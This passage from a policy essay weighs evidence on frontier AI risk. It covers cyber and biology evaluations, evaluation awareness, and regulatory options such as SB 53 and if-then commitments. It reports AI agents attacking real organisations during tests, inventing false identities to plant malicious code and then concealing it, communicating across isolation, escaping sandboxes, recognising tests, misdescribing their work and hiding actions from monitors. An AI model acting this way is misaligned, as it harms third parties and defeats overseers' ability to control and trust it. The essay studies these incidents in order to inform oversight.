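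The result still falls short of the second grade, for reasons listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the attack. One of the usual Windows protections was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

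Other features of the test may have understated what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better tools or a human partner could have improved the results. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

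Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to realistic conditions, because its challenges use real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of each group. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

AISI also produces something like the trajectory analysis that Newsom wanted. Its researchers estimate the length of cyber task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 they had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so researchers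 can no longer use those tasks to find its limits.

People have also begun to use AI in real attacks. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions lost some online services for days after one of the attacks. These attacks did damage, though far less than a catastrophe would. They are weak evidence of marginal risk unless someone can establish what the attackers would have achieved without AI.

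### Novices in a biology laboratory

Measuring marginal risk requires a comparison group. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76, the comparison group, to use the internet alone. Participants had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used AI.

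Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The available models included o3, which had beaten most expert virologists on a written test, and their safety filters were off. A very high score at the first grade therefore didn't lead to a clear advantage at the second.

The participants' reports suggest why. People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to handle equipment. The models also often gave wrong answers on a task that required choosing the right materials, and beginners can't easily spot such mistakes.

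AI may still have helped a little. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

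So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

We can use those figures to work out how much the null result should reassure an official. Suppose she initially thinks it equally likely that AI doubles a novice's odds and that it makes no difference. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time in the first case and about 95% in the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.67, so the result lowers her probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. If she had been worried about a tripling instead, the result would lower that probability from 50% to 22%. The exact counts should lower both figures further, because slightly fewer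 people finished in the AI group, but that group's better results in growing cells should raise them.

The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners several times better at this work, but weak evidence against a smaller improvement. It did not test what trained biologists could do with the same models. It also did not test whether anyone could carry out a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. The average result may also be the wrong measure, because an attack needs only one capable group.

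The trial tells us even less about later models. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In cyber security, a single new model succeeded repeatedly where earlier ones had repeatedly failed. Biology may change more slowly, since better advice doesn't give a beginner manual skill. But a null result from 2025 can't establish that, and it should count for less with each new generation of models until someone repeats the trial.

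### The incidents of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during security tests. These attacks fall under the fourth grade, unauthorised actions in the real world.

In the largest attack, about 700 OpenAI agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

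OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Agents' unauthorised actions can therefore go unnoticed by their developer for days, so a lack of known incidents is less reassuring than it would be if developers noticed at once.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

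AISI had detected its own incident two days earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

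Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. But one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than nine independent runs would be.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

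### Misaligned models or badly configured tests

One explanation is that people set up the tests badly and the agents pursued the goals they were given. AISI's staff deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task couldn't be solved within its proper limits. The instructions didn't specifically forbid deceiving people or using the internet in other ways. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

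It's also uncertain whether the agents treated their targets as real, because AISI found mixed evidence. If an agent reasoned as though everything it encountered was part of an exercise, its actions may be weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

The other explanation is that the models were misaligned. Some agents broke the limits even when their instructions contained what they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI says the instructions also named several systems as out of scope, so the agents had some notice of the limits. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This concealment is hard to explain as an innocent misunderstanding, although an agent might also do it while playing the part of an attacker.

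The explanations conflict less than they seem. Misalignment covers unintended actions as well as unintended aims, and nobody at AISI wanted an agent to deceive a stranger, so the episode counts as misalignment even if a bad prompt triggered it. AISI wrote about "alignment failures" when it discussed the incident again in October. The useful question is whether the behaviour would continue once people fixed the tests.

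On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. According to The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Problems specific to the July tests can't explain this. But AISI had again switched off the filters, and an agent whose reasoning identifies a test as a simulation may behave differently from one dealing with real people. The result is good evidence at the third grade but only suggestive about ordinary use.

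Much remains undemonstrated. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The agents were pursuing tasks people had set them. Nobody died in the incidents, and none involved an AI system that had long-term aims of its own or resisted determined efforts to stop it. A catastrophe would require an AI system to cause much more serious harm and keep going despite people's attempts to contain it.

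Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. This rating is compatible with the incidents, because overall risk depends on how often a model misbehaves, how much damage it could do and how well people supervise it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it also disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Outsiders would need to know which of these factors the rating depends on, since a risk kept low by close supervision would rise if the supervision lapsed.

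### Why tests miss real dangers

A test may not give a model enough time or computing power. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a test range that imitates an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers along the way. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version finished the range by May.

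Some dangerous AI abilities have few tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 public benchmark questions that found none about escaping human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help. AISI did release a test for self-replication in 2025, but a model can do well on the usual benchmarks without anyone having checked these abilities.

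Tests can also overstate an agent's abilities. Caban reports that on one set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and an agent that finds a shortcut to the answer may look more skilled than it is.

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent did something dangerous in 1 run out of 1,000, there would be an 89% chance of seeing nothing dangerous in 122 runs. It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If people gave the same agent 100,000 tasks a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times daily.

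The hardest problem is that models increasingly tell tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported. This is called *evaluation awareness*. In April 2026 AISI's engineers described an agent that, inside a sealed-off test environment, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite measures meant to prevent this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how someone will grade them. A week after publishing it, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

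A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will pass even if it is dangerous. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* treats some of Astra's apparently better behaviour as a warning sign. That may be too suspicious as a general rule, because a safe model would also behave well, and good behaviour is evidence of danger only if dangerous models show it more often than safe ones. But it's right to ask how a dangerous model would have done on the same test.

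### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose a test catches 80% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do, while safe models always pass. An official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the model then passes the test. The table shows what she should now think the chance is, depending on what share of dangerous models would recognise the test. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that a model that recognises the test once will recognise it every time.

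| Share of dangerous models that recognise the test | Probability of danger after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | Almost zero |
| 25% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

One pass removes most of the official's worry if no dangerous model can recognise the test, but less than a fifth of it if three quarters of dangerous models can. If she is considering a safeguard with an evidence threshold of 5%, a pass is a good reason to drop the safeguard in the first case, but she should keep it in the second.

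She may not know which row applies. If she thinks none and 75% are equally likely, the test would miss half of dangerous models on average, and after a pass she should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 5.3%, just above her threshold. Research into how often models recognise tests could therefore change her decision even if she learned nothing new about this model.

Repeating the same test helps little. If 75% of dangerous models recognize the test, nine more passes lower the probability that a model is dangerous by only half a percentage point, because the models that recognize it would pass every time.

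A different kind of test would provide much more evidence. If the model that passed once also passed a second test, which dangerous models could not recognise and which caught 80% of them, the probability that it is dangerous would fall from 8.2% to about 1.7%. Testers could try to build such a test from records of ordinary work, or watch what the model does once people are using it. Watching real use avoids the problem of models recognising a test, but any harm the model does during that time affects its users or others.

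## Matching AI rules to the strength of the evidence

When tests leave an official unsure whether a model is dangerous, she has options other than banning it or doing nothing. She could require the developer to publish how it tests its models, forbid the developer to train anything more powerful, or choose one of several measures in between. Each requires a different amount of evidence, because each would do a different amount of harm if the model turned out to be safe.

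### From disclosure to a halt

The table lists seven measures roughly from cheapest to most expensive and uses Hill's grades of evidence where they fit. The order is a judgement, since nobody has good figures for most of the costs.

| Measure | What a false alarm would cost | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time and perhaps some trade secrets | Slight |
| Incident reporting | Staff time, mostly when something goes wrong | Slight |
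| Whistleblower protection | Investigations of mistaken complaints | Slight |
| Independent audit | Fees, delays and outsiders' access to secrets | Slight to fair |
| Release conditions | People lose a model, or some of its uses, for a while | Fair, and about the model in question |
| Licensing | Delays for every developer, and fewer new competitors | Strong, including evidence that mistakes would be hard to correct after release |
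| Halt to training | Lost or delayed benefits from every model affected | Very strong for a long halt, much weaker for a short one |

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection impose little burden, partly because the burden is smallest when nothing is wrong, since a developer with no incidents has none to report. An audit is a burden whether or not anything is wrong, and it can also mislead people if the auditor relies on tests that models distinguish from ordinary use.

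Release conditions deprive the public of some uses of a model. If a developer has to block questions about making viruses, the model will also refuse some biologists' legitimate questions. But a regulator who learns that a condition was a mistake can lift it, and most of the harm then stops.

Under licensing, no developer may go ahead until the regulator agrees. This puts the burden of proof on every developer, including those with harmless models. Phillips and Goodman disliked the same feature of strict precautionary rules. Licensing makes most sense when a release can't be undone. For example, a developer can't recall copies of a model's weights (the files containing what the model has learned) after publishing them.

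The cost of a halt depends on its length. Suppose a year-long halt costs half as much as the loss it would avert, so its threshold is 50%. An 11-day halt would cost about 3% as much as the year-long one. If 11 days were long enough to fix the problem and avert the same loss, the threshold would be about 1.5%.

A cheap measure doesn't always have a low threshold, because it may achieve very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $100 billion if the hazard is real. A licensing system costs $10 billion and averts half of the loss, so its threshold is a 20% chance that the hazard is real. A disclosure rule costs $20 million. If it averts 1% of the loss, its threshold is 2%, but if it averts only 0.1%, its threshold is also 20%. The case for disclosure therefore depends on how much loss it would avert as well as on its low cost.

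### Process and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues supply the missing part of that argument, which rests on their distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. For AI, disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and audits are process rules, while a licence requirement or a halt is substantive. A release condition is a process rule if it only requires the developer to publish a test result, and a substantive rule if it requires the model to pass the test.

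They argue that ignorance about AI's dangers can justify delaying substantive rules, but that it is also a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

The licensing example shows how much that evidence could be worth. Suppose the official thinks there is a 15% chance that the hazard is real, which is below the 20% threshold, so she shouldn't introduce licensing yet. Suppose also that a reporting rule would reveal a real hazard half of the time, early enough to introduce licensing, and would never raise a false alarm. There is then a 7.5% chance that the reports reveal a hazard, in which case licensing would avert $50 billion in harm at a cost of $10 billion, a net gain of $40 billion. The reporting rule is therefore worth $3 billion on average, even if it prevents no harm by itself. If the rule cost $20 million, it would break even at a 0.1% chance of a real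 hazard.

That result depends on the government being willing to act on the reports. If it would never introduce licensing, whatever it learned, the reporting rule in this example would waste $20 million.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for process regulation. Under some of them, developers would have to register their most capable models with the government, including any they never released, record how much computing power they used, and document how they would shut a model down. Another would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers, so that unusually poor records could count against a company. In February 2025 they credited the European Union with fully meeting nine of the objectives and the United States with one, for having a government institute that studied AI risks.

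One objection is that these requirements would be too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly promised to follow even the most demanding practices on their list, such as risk assessments. But a rule that only requires what companies already do adds little safety, except by binding companies that have made no such promises and stopping the others from abandoning theirs.

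The technology industry's estimate of the burden is much larger. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a trade association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which the economist counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is little help in estimating the cost of reporting rules for a few frontier developers.

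Matt Schruers, who runs the association, made a better argument to a panel in December 2026. He said that inconsistent state rules could burden small businesses most and drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reason for one national standard, but it is a weaker objection to rules that apply mainly to very large companies.

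A second objection is that a bad rule may become entrenched, though governments do sometimes withdraw AI rules. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety soon after taking office in January 2025. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with one that drops many important safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). These cases don't show that a useless rule would disappear, because powerful people wanted both rules gone. Pointless paperwork that causes little trouble could survive for decades, so an expiry date is a sensible precaution.

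Critics also worry that process rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say it would be because the information had persuaded policymakers. They think it would be very strange to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses. Their answer is mostly convincing, but legislators can overreact to an alarming report, and an agency that already has staff and a list of companies can impose further rules more easily. Someone who expects a government to use evidence badly can coherently object to collecting it, but can't then also complain that there isn't enough.

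### What governments have enacted

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. The table shows where SB 53 and four other measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who it covers | Costliest kind of measure included |
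|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers using over 10^26 operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Disclosure and incident reporting |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large AI developers | Independent audit |
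| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 | All such models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Release conditions |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Six companies | Independent audit |

None of these measures requires anyone to show that a model is dangerous before it applies. The laws identify frontier models mostly by the number of calculations used in training, which is a poor guide to risk. Like the bill Newsom vetoed, SB 53 leaves out smaller models. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, but they would want a careful comparison of benefits and drawbacks for a rule that blocked releases. Bommasani and colleagues also accept thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to change both the number and what it measures.

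SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluations, according to McGuireWoods (2025), but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

The rules on incidents are less sensible. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators had narrowed the definition to require actual harm for certain kinds of incident.

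The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it wouldn't have counted as a loss of control. It might have qualified under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. Reporting is a small burden, and a regulator can learn as much from a near miss as from an injury, so the threshold for requiring a report should be low. But for a loss of control, California requires the strongest possible evidence, an actual injury, before a report is due.

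The reports also won't automatically become public evidence, because they are exempt from the state's public records law. Under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, state officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but they must first consider trade secrets and security.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one occurred or learn facts that make it reasonable to think so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably behind the July attack until a week after it ended, so when the 72 hours start can matter more than the length of the deadline.

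Every three months, large developers will also have to summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This is useful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened its registration portal and set up a unit in the attorney general's office to enforce AI laws.

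The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California legislators cut their state's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large developer, so it gives such a company little reason to report something embarrassing. A rule with a weak penalty has a low F, but it may also have a low M.

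The European Union goes further. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The amount of computation used in training is enough to trigger the developer's duties, but the Commission has to justify withdrawing a model in each case, as it should for a stronger measure.

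In the one-page White House accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised to monitor their models, check that their controls work and hire an outside auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) calls it a light approach and notes that Trump described it as "self-policing". The companies met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. The accord's terms go further than SB 53's because they include an audit, but nobody can penalise a company that doesn't comply.

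Congress has passed no comparable law. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants to allow stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

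Other proposals would restrict AI developers much more. One business group wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions support for mandatory kill switches and for bans on superintelligence. At the start of December 2026, no American law required a licence to train a frontier model or ordered a halt to training.

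### If-then commitments

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree about what to do if a particular danger appears. Holden Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, developed this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. An if-then commitment specifies a capability and the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it. One of his examples is a model that could guide a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction. Someone who thinks no such model will ever exist can accept the commitment because she expects it never to take effect.

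Such a promise makes waiting for evidence more reasonable, provided that the tests find the danger in time and the developer keeps its word.

A developer also has to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new models are dangerous. Of the dangerous models, 50% fail the tests, 45% get an inconclusive result, and 5% pass. Of the safe models, 25% get an inconclusive result and 75% pass.

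After an unclear result, there is about a 31% chance that a model is dangerous. If the developer applies safeguards only when a test has demonstrated the danger, half of all dangerous models will go without them. If it applies them whenever it can't rule out the danger, only 5% of dangerous models will go without them, but a quarter of safe models will have them too. The cautious rule is clearly better for safeguards that are justified at a 10% chance of danger, but an unclear result isn't enough for a long halt that requires a 50% chance.

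"Cannot rule out" therefore suits measures that impose little burden, and only if someone has said what would count as ruling the danger out. Taken literally, the phrase applies to every danger, even the world ending tonight. In this example, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 1.6%. Anyone who treats that as low enough is choosing a threshold, even if a company presents the choice as a technical finding.

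Anthropic used the cautious rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters that blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

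Similarly, OpenAI that July treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear advantage for beginners who used models from that period. If this was a false alarm about beginners, it did little harm, because most users never ask about making viruses. The trial was also too small to show that the companies were wrong to act.

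In cybersecurity, the suspicion soon grew stronger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It rated the model Critical on 1 September, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating was OpenAI's own, but the model's success on AISI's hardest simulated network gives it some support.

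OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The rating led to conditions on the release rather than a ban. Whether that was strict enough depends on how well the restrictions work, which the rating doesn't measure.

### When caution is expensive

Filters and access controls cost a company much less than stopping work. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer stop on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

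That change did not follow from evidence that AI was safer, but it can still make sense under the formula, because M includes only the loss that acting would avert. Suppose five companies each contribute a fifth of a danger. A company that stops alone removes at most a fifth, and less if its customers and researchers move to the other four. It also loses much of its business, although what its rivals gain is not a loss to society. A pause can therefore ruin a company that does it alone but be worthwhile for everyone if all five do it together.

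This is a good argument for having a government coordinate a halt, but it doesn't show that a halt is unnecessary. It also illustrates the trouble with voluntary if-then commitments. Anthropic was free to change its planned response to a danger, and it did so before anyone knew whether the danger would arise.

OpenAI's training pauses followed the evidence more closely. In August 2026, the company announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) links the decision to security risks the company had found in Astra. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

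OpenAI used the 11-day September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its own restricted environments, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, reached the live internet and discovered ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

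That is close to the short halt described earlier, which needs less evidence because it does little harm and fixes something. The evidence was also much stronger than a suspicion, since agents had already attacked real companies. The halt does not show that OpenAI would accept a year-long one on similar evidence, or that the repairs were enough. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes some effort.

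OpenAI also called off the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

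OpenAI applied a release condition here in roughly the right way. The evidence concerned the particular model, and the delay was less than two months. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A harder test of the company's caution would be a model that customers love and that fails only an evaluation of some danger to other people.

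### Who pays, and who decides

OpenAI bore the burden of its pauses, but some of the earlier harm fell on outsiders. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack that arose from another company's test. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These outsiders were in much the same position as the Lancashire mule-spinners.

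A company that pays the full cost of a safeguard but bears only part of the harm it would prevent will set its threshold for acting too high, even if it is honest and careful. Suppose a safeguard would cost the company 10 and avert a loss of 100, of which the company would suffer 20. The company gains from the safeguard only if the probability of the loss is above 50%, whereas society gains if it is above 10%. Liability for the harm, or a rule made by someone else, can close that gap. Yet under SB 53 and the White House accord, companies still largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

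In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority decide how much risk from an AI system is acceptable. They complain that the major frameworks for regulating AI don't define acceptable risk in numbers. The authority would set a maximum probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies, and engineers would then test whether a system meets that limit. This resembles Jeffrey's division between the scientist who supplies a probability and the person who decides whether it is high enough.

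Aviation already works like this. A critical function such as flight control must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per working hour. No one could establish that for an AI model by testing alone, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Levy and Perl test their method on an automatic braking system, where engineers can define failure exactly. They also exclude deliberate attacks, so the method can't certify that a model would refuse to help a determined terrorist.

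An authority could still say in advance which evidence would lead to which measure. For example, it could require outside tests for every frontier model, restrict a model's release if those tests were inconclusive about a serious danger, and introduce licensing only if there were signs that developers couldn't control what they had released. A legislature would be the natural body to choose these triggers, since the public bears the risk and loses the benefits if a regulator is too cautious.

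Someone other than the developer would need to say whether a trigger had been reached. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, reported that they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.
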